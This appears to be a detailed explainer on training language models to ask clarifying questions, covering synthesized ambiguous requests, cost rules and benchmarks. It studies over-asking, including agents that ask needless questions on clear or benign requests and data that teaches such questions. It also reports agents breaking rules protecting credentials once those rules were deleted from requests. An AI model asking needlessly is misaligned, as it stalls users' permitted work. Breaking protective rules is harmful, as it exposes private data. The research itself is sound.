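# Fine-tuning language models on synthesized ambiguous instructions to teach clarification

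## What clarification training is and why it is needed

Clarification training fine-tunes a language model to ask the user a question when a request leaves open what the user wants. A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Assistants built on these models usually respond to an unclear request by picking one interpretation and answering that. To change this, researchers mostly create their own training data. They take clear requests, remove or blur a detail in each, and train the model to ask about that detail.

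The request "write a function that increments a list by a number" is ambiguous. A model that guesses will probably write a function that adds the number to every element, so that the list 1, 2, 3 and the number 4 give 5, 6, 7. A user who wanted to put the number at the end of the list, giving 1, 2, 3, 4, would get code that runs without an error message but does the wrong thing. A model that asks would reply with something like "Should the function add the number to each element, or append it to the list?" and write the code after the user answers. Answering takes the user a few seconds. A wrong guess may take about as little time to fix if the user reads the code straight away, or it may take an afternoon of debugging.

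An ambiguous request has two or more plausible readings that call for different responses. An underspecified request lacks a fact that the model needs to fulfil it. "Increment this list by the usual amount" has only one reading, but the model cannot know the amount. A contradictory request makes demands that no single response can meet, such as asking for a function that adds 4 to every element of a list and returns the list unchanged.

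Ambiguity and underspecification are hard to separate in practice. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) sorts ambiguous questions into six types, but some of its examples are underspecified, such as "Who was the president?", which lacks a year. "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" is ambiguous in the stricter sense, since the asker may want a literal translation or the name of the flower with that cultural role. Most synthesized "ambiguity" is underspecification, probably because deleting a fact is easier than writing a sentence with two plausible readings.

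A clarifying question asks the user for information that would settle which response is right. Abstaining means declining to answer without asking for that information. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, illustrates the difference with an example. A user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI rejects both the reply "I can't answer that" and a guess that the pill looks like ibuprofen. It approves a reply that says the label is hard to make out and asks for the name of the medication. Abstaining makes sense when nobody in the conversation has the missing fact, but here the user has the bottle and can probably read the label.

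A model can also give one answer for each reading of the instruction. For the list function, this is arguably better than asking, since both versions fit in a dozen lines. It stops working when there are many readings or the answers are long, and it doesn't work for actions, because an assistant cannot book both flights and let the user pick.

### When a question is worth its cost

The rule that clarification training tries to instil compares two costs. Let p be the probability of the most likely reading, E the cost of acting on a wrong reading, and Q the cost of a question. The model should ask when

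(1 − p) × E > Q

Suppose the best reading is 70% likely, and the penalty is 10 for an error and 1 for a question. Guessing then has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 10 = 3, which exceeds 1, so the model should ask. If the best reading is 95% likely, the expected penalty falls to 0.5 and the model should answer. It should also answer at 70% if the penalty for an error is only 2, since 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. In general, the model should ask when p, the probability of the best reading, is below 1 − Q/E, where Q is the penalty for a question and E is the penalty for an error. This threshold is 90% when E is 10 and 50% when E is 2, so the right threshold depends on the task.

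People seem to behave roughly this way. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models the choice with expected regret, which is how much someone can expect to lose by acting now rather than with full information. The model predicts that uncertainty matters most when a wrong act would cause a large loss. In the example above, a drop in p from 95% to 70% raises the expected loss by 2.5 when the loss from an error is 10, but by only 0.25 when it is 1. Two experiments tested the prediction, one with purely verbal responses and one in which participants could also act. The results suggest that people seek clarification in proportion to the risk of a substantial loss.

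The simple rule assumes that the user's reply removes all of the uncertainty. If a badly chosen question removes only a quarter of the expected loss, it saves 0.75 in the first example and is no longer worth asking. The rule also assumes that the model doesn't tell the user when it guesses. A model that answers and states its assumption lets the user catch a mistake early, which lowers E and often makes the question unnecessary.

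An experiment in *CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) shows how much Q matters. CLAM uses prompting, without training, to have a model classify each question as ambiguous or clear and ask for clarification only if it is ambiguous. The test set had 200 ambiguous trivia questions and 200 clear counterparts. A correct answer scored 1, but the researchers multiplied that score by a penalty factor if the model had first asked for clarification of a clear question. They mainly used a factor of 0.8, which they call arbitrary, and also report results for a range of factors.

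| Score (%) | Factor 0.5 | Factor 0.8 | Factor 1.0 (needless questions are free) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default model | 34.25 | 34.25 | 34.25 |
| Always ask | 40.37 | 48.25 | 53.5 |
| Ask selectively (CLAM) | 53.88 | 54.40 | 54.75 |

A model that asks about every request does almost as well as one that asks only about ambiguous requests when there is no penalty for over-asking, meaning asking about requests that are already clear enough to fulfil. Nearly all of the case for selectivity depends on that penalty. This test set was built so that half of its requests were ambiguous. If ambiguous requests are rarer in ordinary use, always asking would look worse there than it does here.

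### What developers say their assistants should do

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec includes a version of this rule. It tells models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking, and to look for the missing information in the context, in files or on the web before turning to the user. In conversation, the model should by default attempt the request and mention what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too unclear.

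OpenAI's worked examples show when the model should ask for clarification. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and add that the user may have meant another Rochester; opening with "New York or Minnesota?" counts as a violation. If a user asks for the roster of "the giants", the model should ask which team, unless it remembers that this user follows San Francisco. It should also ask questions when a user requests a Valentine's Day card for their husband, because a generic card would hardly move the conversation forward. If a developer tells it to translate Python into JavaScript and output only code, it should not ask questions, even though the runtime environment is unstated, presumably because the developer's software expects only code.

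The formula fits these cases fairly well. A wrong roster does no more harm than a wrong list of colleges, so the difference between Rochester and the Giants must come from p. One city is the likely meaning of "Rochester", while "the Giants" could plausibly mean any of several teams.

For agents, meaning models that act through software tools, E can be far larger. One of OpenAI's examples of a harmful wrong assumption is sending an ex a text meant for a spouse. When an agent's goals are unclear, OpenAI wants it to err on the side of caution and minimize irreversible harm. But it also wants agents to settle budget, permissions and side effects with the user before they start, because repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could get users into the habit of approving everything. A fixed Q doesn't account for this effect, because each extra question makes the answers to later ones less reliable.

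OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats that the company expects agents to fill in details on their own while controlling side effects, and acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. The policy on asking for clarification seems to have been stable since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to that policy in the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions of the Model Spec, though both entries mention smaller edits without giving details.

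Microsoft gives similar advice in undated design guidance for AI products. Its example is an assistant that places phone calls and does not know which of two Bills the user wants, where a short question may do less harm than calling the wrong one. Microsoft's *Pattern 10A* tells product teams to choose how uncertain the system must be before it asks a question, and to consider not interrupting the user when confidence is high. It recommends the pattern only for systems that can compute their own uncertainty, which is hard for a language model. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) generally favors cultivating judgment over strict rules and decision procedures, and a fixed numerical threshold would fit poorly with that preference.

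### Why ordinary fine-tuning produces guessing

The easiest way to get a model to ask questions is to tell it to in the prompt. Kuhn and colleagues instructed a model to ask for clarification whenever a question was ambiguous or imprecise, but the score rose only from 34.25 to 37.50 because the model still rarely asked. This result explains why researchers turned to training, but it is a poor guide to what prompting achieves today, since the model was from 2022 and current ones follow instructions much better.

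Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned from a large body of text and continues its training on a smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) each example consists of a request x and a target response y, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the target more probable. It does so by lowering the cross-entropy loss:

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the t-th token of the target, given the request and the earlier target tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3, so training pushes hardest on unlikely target tokens. Preference learning instead uses pairs of responses to the same request, one marked better, and makes the better one more likely relative to the other.

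Whether the model asks or answers depends largely on the first few tokens of its response. Suppose a share q of the requests that the model cannot tell apart have a question as their target. If the model opens with a question with probability π, the average loss from that choice is −q log π − (1 − q) log(1 − π), which is lowest at π = q. So the model learns to ask as often as questions appear in the targets for those requests. In an ordinary instruction dataset, every target is an answer, so q is zero and training drives π towards zero for clear and unclear requests alike. When a request was ambiguous, the person who wrote the target chose one reading without saying so, and the model learns to choose as that person did.

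This account has some support, but none of the work quoted here tests it directly. Kuhn and colleagues conjecture that models rarely ask clarifying questions because their training data contain few dialogues with such questions, and they leave a proper investigation to later work. Su and Cardie find that models often recognize ambiguity when told to judge it but rarely ask about it. They suspect that the reward also contributes, because training would favour confident answers if human raters prefer responses that look immediately useful. This is also a hypothesis, since their experiments measured the behaviour of finished models.

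Neither E nor Q appears in the SFT loss. They affect training only through someone's decision about which requests, and what proportion of them, get a question as their target.

### From search engines to language models

Work on clarifying questions began in search and question answering, before chat assistants were common. Aliannejadi and colleagues released two collections of search queries with clarifying questions and replies, Qulac in 2019 and ClariQ in 2020. ClariQ's human labelers rated each query from 1 to 4 for how much it needed clarification. Xu and colleagues built CLAQUA in 2019, partly from questions in which one name could refer to two different entities. Systems at the time typically used a model built specifically to detect unclear queries, and some could only pick their question from a fixed set.

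In *Assistance with large language models* (2022), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger trained one model both to ask clarifying questions and to answer. They used AmbigQA, which pairs 4,749 vague questions with the clear questions that each might have meant. For 611 of the vague questions, human labelers wrote a clarifying question and, for each intended meaning, a reply, which made 1,771 short dialogues. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, on three kinds of example: 12,311 clear questions with answers as targets, the 611 vague questions with clarifying questions as targets, and the dialogues with final answers as targets. Only the label at the start of each target, "A" or "Clarifying Q", indicated which questions were vague.

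In the evaluation, a second copy of GPT-3 simulated the user, answering clarifying questions with the intended question in its prompt. The trained model's accuracy on vague questions was 16.1%, compared with 14.0% for a baseline that could only answer, while accuracy on clear questions stayed at about 24%. When the researchers forced the trained model to answer vague questions directly, its accuracy fell to 13.4%, so the small gain came from asking clarifying questions.

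The model still missed many vague questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues report an error rate of 44.6% for failing to ask about vague questions and 1.2% for asking about clear ones. (They call these the false omission and false discovery rates, which strictly mean something else, but their text explains the 44.6% as how often the model failed to ask.) They blame the training data, in which direct answers to clear questions outnumbered clarifying questions by about 20 to 1. The q in the argument above was therefore low, so the model asked only when the evidence of vagueness was strong.

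To check, they trained a second model with only 611 clear questions. The miss rate dropped to 7.1% and the rate of needless questions rose to 12.2%, which supports their explanation. But accuracy fell to 13.1% on vague questions and 16.7% on clear ones. They had balanced the data by discarding 11,700 question-answer pairs, so the second model also trained on far fewer examples of answering. The experiment can't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from this and how much, if any, came from the extra questions. They add that in real applications the best balance would not be known in advance.

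With more vague questions, the researchers could have balanced the data without discarding answers, but people had to write all 611 clarifying questions by hand. Kuhn and colleagues, working at the same time, made ambiguous trivia questions with less work by removing a detail from clear ones. For example, "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?"

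## Turning a clear request into an ambiguous one

Ambiguity injection means rewriting a clear request to make it ambiguous, underspecified or contradictory. Kuhn and colleagues did this by replacing a name or noun with a pronoun or a more general phrase, so that each altered question lacked only one fact. Researchers now usually have a language model do the rewriting. This is cheap and works on long requests, but some of the rewrites are still clear, so most of the difficulty is in checking them.

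### The recipe

The process starts with a clear request that has a known correct result. Suppose a user gives this request to an agent that can read and write files:

> Read orders.csv, find the ten customers who spent the most in March, and save their names to top_customers.csv.

A short program can compare the agent's file with the right list. The agent should also be able to do the original task, since otherwise the researchers can't attribute a failure after the rewrite to the missing detail.

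The second step splits the request into pieces of information. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW* (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows), have a language model label each piece as part of the goal (what to produce), a constraint (limits and rules), an input (where the data are) or context. The model also scores each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 on two scales. Criticality is high if a wrong value would make the task fail, and guessability is high if the agent could recover the value on its own. The researchers then rank the pieces by

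priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

In the example, "top_customers.csv" has a priority of 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because a wrong file name fails the check and nothing else in the request gives the name. "orders.csv" is just as critical, but an agent could find the file by listing the folder, so its guessability is 0.5 and its priority is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

The third step removes, blurs or contradicts a piece:

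| Operation | Altered request | Question that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a premise | Read orders.csv, find the customers who spent the most in March, and save their names to top_customers.csv. | How many customers should the list contain? |
| Delete the goal | Read orders.csv and save the result to top_customers.csv. | What should I work out from the orders? |
| Use vaguer wording | Read orders.csv, find the ten best customers in March, and save their names to top_customers.csv. | Does "best" mean the highest spending, the most orders or something else? |
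| Add a conflicting statement | Read orders.csv, find the ten customers who spent the most in March, and save their names to top_customers.csv. The file must contain exactly five names. | Should the file list five customers or ten? |

Only the vaguer wording gives a sentence with several plausible readings. The two deletions produce underspecified requests, although a reader might still guess the deleted goal from the file name "top_customers.csv".

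*ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025) uses sets to define unclear coding problems. H is the set of programs that meet the stated requirements, and H* is the set that the user would accept. For a clear problem, the two sets are the same. Deleting a requirement or making its wording vaguer enlarges H, so the model can write a program that meets every stated requirement but that the user would not accept. Conflicting requirements leave H empty, because no program can meet them all.

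A contradiction is also easier to find than a gap. The words "ten" and "five" both appear in the altered request, but a model can notice a missing number only if it knows the task needs one. A dataset that mixes contradictions and gaps may therefore partly measure how well a model compares sentences. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) avoids this with a rewriting prompt for maths problems that explicitly forbids contradictions. The prompt tells the model to remove or obscure at least one critical piece of information, so that the problem no longer has a unique answer, and to stay close to the original in topic and style.

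### Writing the question

The fourth step produces the clarifying question that the trained model should learn to ask. The question writer, usually also a language model, is given both the original and the altered request, so it can identify that the number ten was removed and ask about that. With only the altered request, it might ask whether refunds count as spending or whether the list should include email addresses. These are reasonable questions, but a simulated user with only the original request couldn't answer them, because that request doesn't contain the answers.

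The trained model will receive only the altered request. Training it on a target question like "The original request said ten customers. Is that still right?" would teach it to make up references to text it was never given. Wu and colleagues therefore forbid the question writer to mention the original problem, but that rule doesn't catch every leak. "Do you want the top ten?" never mentions the original, but its number comes from there, and the trained model could only guess it. "How many customers should the list contain?" avoids this problem because it uses only the altered request.

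Pu and colleagues have the same model write the altered request and its expected questions in one step. The model must also give a reason for asking by describing what would go wrong if the agent assumed a wrong value.

The last step is to check the rewritten requests. *Asking What Matters* (2026) used GPT-5 to rewrite each of the 500 software issues in the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark three times, each time omitting randomly chosen categories of information. The researchers read 50 of the 1,500 rewrites to confirm that each one omitted the intended information, kept everything else and still looked like a plausible issue. Because a rewrite can pass all three tests and still contain enough information to fix the software, they ran a separate analysis on 700 of the rewrites to find out how much the omissions mattered.

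### Deletions that leave nothing to ask about

Deleting words from a request doesn't always make it ambiguous. If the folder contains only one file of orders, an agent can find it without the name "orders.csv". H is larger than before, but the agent is very unlikely to pick anything outside H*. Under the earlier rule for when to ask, p is close to 1, so asking a question isn't worthwhile.

One published example in LHAW seems to come close to this. In the original, an agent is asked to calculate each employee's total earnings from attendance data and salary rates, and to create a payroll file with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". The rewrite deletes the instruction to calculate earnings but keeps the column names. The agent is expected to ask what calculation to perform, but a competent agent can probably work that out from the words "Total Earnings".

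A deletion can also leave a different but complete request, and larger deletions make this more likely. Without "in March", the example becomes "find the ten customers who spent the most", which is a complete request. An agent that adds up every order in the file has followed it exactly, but its list will probably fail a check that expects the figures for March. Pu and colleagues give the example of "Find me all users between the age of 18-34", which becomes a different valid task when the age range is removed.

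The priority score doesn't protect against this. "In March" gets the highest possible priority because a wrong period ruins the result and an agent cannot guess the month. But the agent can't guess it because nothing in the remaining text suggests that the request ever specified a month.

Both kinds of failed deletion produce requests labeled "unclear" that a sensible assistant would simply carry out. Training on these examples teaches a model to ask unnecessary clarifying questions, and a test that includes them penalizes a model for correctly carrying out the request.

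### Testing a deletion by running an agent

Pu and colleagues, who work at the AI data company Scale AI, test each altered request by having an agent attempt it several times. Each run ends in a terminal state, which records the checkpoints that the agent passed and failed. Let c be the number of successful runs and |S| the number of different terminal states. The researchers then sort the altered requests into four classes:

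| Class | Condition | What could happen in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | c = 0 | Without "top_customers.csv", each run invents a different file name and fails the check. |
| Divergent | c > 0 and \|S\| > 1 | Without "ten", one run happens to list ten customers and the others do not. |
| Benign | c > 0 and \|S\| = 1 | Without "orders.csv", every run finds the file and succeeds. |
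| New task | c = 0 and \|S\| = 1 | Without "in March", every run ranks the customers by all their orders. |

The conditions for "outcome-critical" and "new task" overlap because a deletion could make every run fail in the same way. To separate them, the researchers show a judge model the altered request and the agent's final responses. If every run reached the same answer and that answer completes the altered request as written, they classify the request as a new task and discard it.

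The source tasks came from three benchmarks: TheAgentCompany, where agents do office work in a simulated software company; SWE-Bench Pro, where they repair real software; and MCP-Atlas, where they choose and use software tools. For TheAgentCompany, Pu and colleagues began with 33 tasks and kept the 13 on which the reference models passed at least half of the checkpoints on average. They then deleted one or two pieces at a time to produce 233 altered requests, of which 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. The benign requests and new tasks (14% of the total) left nothing to ask about, even though the researchers had already used the priority scores to filter the pieces. The divergent requests (another 23%) stopped the agent only some of the time.

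The finished benchmark has 285 altered requests. Pu and colleagues chose to keep some benign ones and set the proportions, so the mix doesn't show how often an ordinary deletion matters.

Later runs broadly support the classification of the MCP-Atlas tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 completed every original task in at least one of three attempts. After the deletions, it completed 14% of the outcome-critical tasks, 73% of the divergent ones and 90% of the benign ones.

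The labels are less reliable on the other two benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the supposedly outcome-critical tasks without asking any questions, while GPT-5.2 solved none, so whether a deletion blocks an agent evidently depends on the agent. Chance also matters, because the released data include three runs per request, and an agent with a 30% chance of success fails all three about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34).

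The problem is more serious for TheAgentCompany, where no reference model solved four of the 13 tasks even in the original wording. Every altered version of those four will probably end with c = 0, whatever the rewrite removed. On this benchmark's outcome-critical requests, the five models in the study succeeded only 45% to 63% of the time when given the full original, so many of the failures must reflect tasks that were too hard.

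The method also relies on the grader to determine which details matter. A missing output file name is outcome-critical if the grader checks for an exact name, even though a real user could rename the file in seconds. For that user, the harm from an error, E in the earlier formula, would be tiny.

Running agents is also expensive. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained on 611 vague questions. If deletions produced outcome-critical requests at the same rate as in TheAgentCompany, collecting 611 of them would take about 975 deletions and, at three runs each, about 2,900 agent runs. Pu and colleagues built their requests for evaluation and left training to future work.

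### How agents fare when they may ask

Pu and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for putting questions to a simulated user. Averaged across models, the share of tasks completed in at least one of three attempts changed as follows:

| Benchmark | Original request (%) | Altered request (%) | Altered request, with questions allowed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96 | 44 | 73 |
| TheAgentCompany | 66 | 30 | 37 |
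| SWE-Bench Pro | 91 | 73 | 79 |

On MCP-Atlas, asking for clarification recovered more than half of the loss, mostly on outcome-critical requests. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 14% to 70% on those requests, but only from 73% to 77% on divergent ones. This is good evidence that the deletions had removed information that the agent needed and a user could supply. The small gain on TheAgentCompany fits the suspicion that many of its tasks were too hard anyway.

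The SWE-Bench Pro average combines very different results across models. GPT-5.2 asked for clarification in 81% of its runs, and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and did not improve, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. But GPT-5.2 also asked in 97% of its runs on MCP-Atlas, where a fifth of the requests were benign, so it can hardly have been choosing which requests to ask about.

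The instructions told the agents that the task might lack critical information and that they should ask for missing details, so they probably asked more often than they would in ordinary use. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

In another experiment, the researchers varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. Over 300 runs, it asked 266 questions when told that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was very busy. Asking questions raised its average checkpoint score by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the busy one. It kept about two thirds of the benefit with fewer than half as many questions, so it seems to have dropped the less useful ones.

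### Deleting a detail or blurring it

Pu and colleagues also compared three ways of hiding the same pieces of information. One of their tasks asks an agent to colour the header cells of a spreadsheet sky blue (#87CEEB) and centre all values horizontally. Deletion leaves "Change the background color of top-header cells". Vaguer wording gives "a specific shade of blue", and a generic phrase gives "an appropriate color". The outcomes on TheAgentCompany, with Gemini 3 Flash as the agent, were:

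| Method | Outcome-critical | Divergent | Benign | New task | Completed in at least one run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 146 | 54 | 15 | 18 | 29.6 |
| Vaguer wording | 173 | 39 | 5 | 12 | 19.2 |
| Generic phrase | 151 | 54 | 10 | 18 | 27.5 |

Vaguer wording blocked the agent most often. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague reference such as "the file" leads agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while a deletion lets them notice that something is missing. The wording of the replacement probably matters too. "A specific shade" implies that the user has a particular colour in mind, so an agent that can ask should do so. "An appropriate color" leaves the choice to the agent, which is close to setting a new task. Deletion can also leave a broken sentence, as when it turned the second instruction into "Make sure all cell values are in their cells". A model could learn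 to react to such sentences instead of the missing fact.

In *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026), vague terms also lowered performance the most. GPT-4o solved 6.7% of coding problems with a vague term, compared with 9.8% with the goal missing and 10.4% with premises missing. But these percentages match 11, 16 and 17 problems out of 164, the size of HumanEval, a benchmark that supplied some of the problems. A difference of five or six problems is weak evidence that vague terms are harder to handle than missing information.

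Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, found the opposite. They took 48 tasks and made six altered versions of each, with the goal, context or constraints either blurred or missing. They then ran five models in four different harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and tools. A run counted as a success only if the agent finished the original task and obeyed all of its constraints, including any that the rewrite had hidden. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with the full request, and far less often with the altered ones:

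| Altered part | Blurred (%) | Missing (%) | Blurred, if questions had been answered (%) | Missing, if questions had been answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0 | 12.5 | 31.6 | 36.6 |
| Context | 27.8 | 19.4 | 34.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints | 33.7 | 0.0 | 36.8 | 3.2 |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask about a missing goal usually failed. To correct for this in the last two columns, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked with the same system's average result on the full request. This generously assumes that one question recovers all the lost information. With the correction, a missing goal does less harm than a blurred one, presumably because agents notice it more easily.

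Results remain worse when information is missing. One likely reason is that Huang and colleagues altered the tool descriptions and the tools' replies as well as the request, and compared the versions to see what information remained. Pu and colleagues altered only the request, so their agents could sometimes find a deleted detail by looking around.

The zero for missing constraints looks like the new-task problem again. Agents finished 77.5% of these tasks, about as many as with the full request, but nearly always broke a rule that was no longer in the request. Some of the rules protected credentials or private data, and a careful agent might have asked before touching those. For other rules, it is hard to say what an agent should have asked.

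In these results, the outcome depends less on whether a detail is deleted or blurred than on whether the agent can find it elsewhere and whether anything in the request suggests that it is missing. The results don't show that either method is harder in general.

### Three question sets checked by judgement

Trivia questions have no folder to explore and no checkpoints, so researchers usually check them by reading them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, made three sets this way: AmbigTriviaQA, AmbigWebQuestions and AmbigFreebaseQA. Each contains 500 ambiguous and 500 clear questions and is based on an existing set of questions with known answers. They used the three sets only to test whether a model trained on AmbigQA would also recognize ambiguity in questions from other sources.

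Kim and colleagues first told GPT-4o to make a question ambiguous by changing how specific a noun phrase was or omitting a crucial detail, while leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. They then asked GPT-4o whether the new question was ambiguous, with multiple possible answers, and kept it if the reply was yes. Because a model may judge its own output too leniently, human annotators compared each remaining question with its original and answered the same yes-or-no question. Kim and colleagues don't report how many questions each check rejected. For comparison, the three senior software engineers who reviewed ClarEval's generated problems discarded or rewrote about 12% of them.

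GPT-4o and the annotators both counted a question as ambiguous if it had multiple valid answers. This criterion accepts some questions that are new tasks rather than ambiguous versions of the originals. Kim and colleagues print three examples from AmbigTriviaQA, and two of them have this flaw. In the first example, "Where in England was actor Nigel Hawthorne born?" became "Where in the UK was the actor born?" This is ambiguous because "the actor" refers to a particular person, and nobody can answer correctly without knowing who it is. But "Who wrote the 19th century novel 'Anna Karenina'?" became "Who wrote a 19th century novel?", to which "Charles Dickens" is a correct and complete answer. Similarly, the third example, "What was the middle name of a former U.S. president?", has many valid answers, and any one of them would do.

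A person might still respond to "Who wrote a 19th century novel?" with a question, because it is such an odd thing to ask. A better check would be whether a correct answer to the new question could be wrong for someone who meant the original. However, "Charles Dickens" is wrong for someone who meant *Anna Karenina*, and the agent's list is wrong for a user who meant March, even though the wording doesn't show that anything is missing in either case. The annotators would therefore also need to judge whether the altered wording, read on its own, refers to something particular without identifying it.

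## Labelling a request as ambiguous from the model's own disagreement

People label questions as ambiguous or clear using their own knowledge, some of which a model may lack. Kim and colleagues give the example of a question about a "national championship". An annotator who knows that tennis and golf both have one will call the question ambiguous. A model that has learned about only one national championship has only one reading of the question, so it cannot distinguish the question from a clear one. If it is trained to respond with a clarifying question anyway, it will learn to do the same for clear questions.

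Kim and colleagues therefore label questions by perceived ambiguity, which they measure from the model's own outputs. These labels are easier to learn, but they don't help a user who meant golf and gets the name of the tennis champion. A model that knows less will also tend to ask fewer clarifying questions, even though its guesses are more likely to be wrong.

A yes-or-no label also omits how likely each reading is. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) points out that "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia. It rarely does, so asking isn't worthwhile. Researchers can try to estimate p, the probability of the best reading, by running the model several times and counting how often its outputs agree.

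### Agreement among sampled answers

A model can give different answers to the same question because it normally draws each token at random from a set of probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. At zero it always picks the most likely one, which gives the "greedy" answer. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM model give one greedy answer to each question and ten more at a temperature of 0.5. Their most successful measure, repetition, is the share of the ten that match the greedy answer, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

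Entropy is a common alternative. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, then

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

This is zero when all the answers agree, and it grows as they spread over more groups. In the following example the answers are invented, and the most common one counts as the greedy answer:

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Repetition | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When did the revolution begin?" | 1775 (5 times), 1789 (3), 1917 (2) | 0.5 | 1.03 |
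| "When did Lexington, Massachusetts, open its first school?" | 1714 (5 times), 1702 (3), 1731 (2) | 0.5 | 1.03 |
| "When did the revolution begin?", put to a model that always assumes the American one | 1775 (10 times) | 1.0 | 0 |

The first two questions get the same scores for different reasons. The revolution question doesn't specify which revolution the user means, whereas the Lexington question is clear but the model lacks the date. A clarifying question would help only with the revolution. The question in the last row is still ambiguous, but a model whose answers all assume the same revolution gets a perfect score for agreement.

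Even by hand, it can be hard to tell whether a model's answer is a factual error or fits another reading of the question. Kim and colleagues asked three models "When did we host the world cup?" and got the answers 1992, 1994 and 1996. They accept 1994, when the United States hosted the football tournament, and mark the other two as factual errors. That may be right, but cricket's World Cup took place in both 1992 and 1996, so those answers could refer to cricket.

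Cole and colleagues found that repetition predicts quite well whether an answer is correct. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. On AmbigQA, repetition reached 0.82, while the probability that the model assigned to its own answer reached 0.73. The methods were much worse at predicting which questions human annotators had labelled ambiguous. The best one was right 58% of the time, while calling every question ambiguous would have been right 53% of the time.

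Asking PaLM directly whether a question was ambiguous didn't work well either. Kuhn and colleagues had more success by prompting a model directly and using the probability of the word "True" as the score. But their rewritten questions contain ambiguous pronouns, which are probably much easier to spot than the accidental ambiguity in AmbigQA. Cole and colleagues suspect that nearly every question is somewhat ambiguous out of context. For example, "Where is the world cup going to be?" usually asks for a country, but a fan in the host country may want to know the cities.

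### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, have a model write several clarifications of a question and then answer it under each one. With Y for the answer and C for the clarification, the total entropy splits into two parts:

H(Y) = I(Y; C) + average of H(Y | C)

The first part measures how much the answers change between clarifications, and serves as the estimate of ambiguity. The second part is the uncertainty that remains after clarification.

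Suppose the model clarifies "the revolution" as the American Revolution half the time, the French 30% of the time and the Russian 20% of the time, and always gives the right date for each. No uncertainty remains after clarification, so the entire 1.03 counts as ambiguity. For the school in Lexington, the answers stay split 5–3–2 whatever the model adds to the question, so the entire 1.03 counts as ignorance. A model that always interprets the phrase as the American Revolution still scores zero for ambiguity, because it has to generate the clarifications itself.

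Zhang and Choi's method, INTENT-SIM, measures disagreement among simulated user replies rather than among answers. The model writes one clarifying question, then replies to it ten times as the user, at a temperature of 0.5. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, groups replies with the same meaning, and the entropy of the groups is the score. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model asked whether the user meant awards won or nominations. 80% of the simulated replies meant awards won, giving an entropy of 0.50. For a request to translate "There, on the trunk" into French, 60% of the replies meant the trunk of a car and 40% a suitcase, giving 0.67.

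Because the replies contain no answers, the model's not knowing the answer should affect the score less. But the score now depends on a clarifying question that may introduce the ambiguity. For example, few people who ask how many Grammys a singer has are thinking of nominations, and the simulated user might never have mentioned them unprompted.

Grouping the replies can fail too. Two replies go into the same group if either implies the other, and groups that share a member merge. A vague reply like "something you can store things in" follows from both "the storage space of a car" and "a large suitcase", so it could put both meanings in one group and reduce the entropy to zero. The score is also coarse, because ten replies with two meanings can split in only five ways, from 9–1 to 5–5.

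Zhang and Choi tested whether the score identifies inputs where clarification improves the result, using six model-task combinations. The AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, so the score was at best a weak predictor. It predicted better than the entropy of the answers in four of the six combinations.

Each method also chose 10% of the inputs for clarification. Choosing at random would give 10% of the improvement available from clarifying every input, and INTENT-SIM gave between 6% and 24%. The claim in the paper's abstract that INTENT-SIM doubles the gain from random choice holds in one of the six cases.

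### Running sampled programs on the same inputs

Disagreement is easier to measure in code, because programs that look different can be compared by running them on the same input. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) has a language model write a few test inputs for a programming request, then makes many more through small random changes, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. The model then writes several programs for the request, and ClarifyGPT runs them on these inputs. If the programs give different outputs for any input, ClarifyGPT treats the request as ambiguous. It then gives the differing programs to the model, which uses them to identify what is unclear and write a clarifying question.

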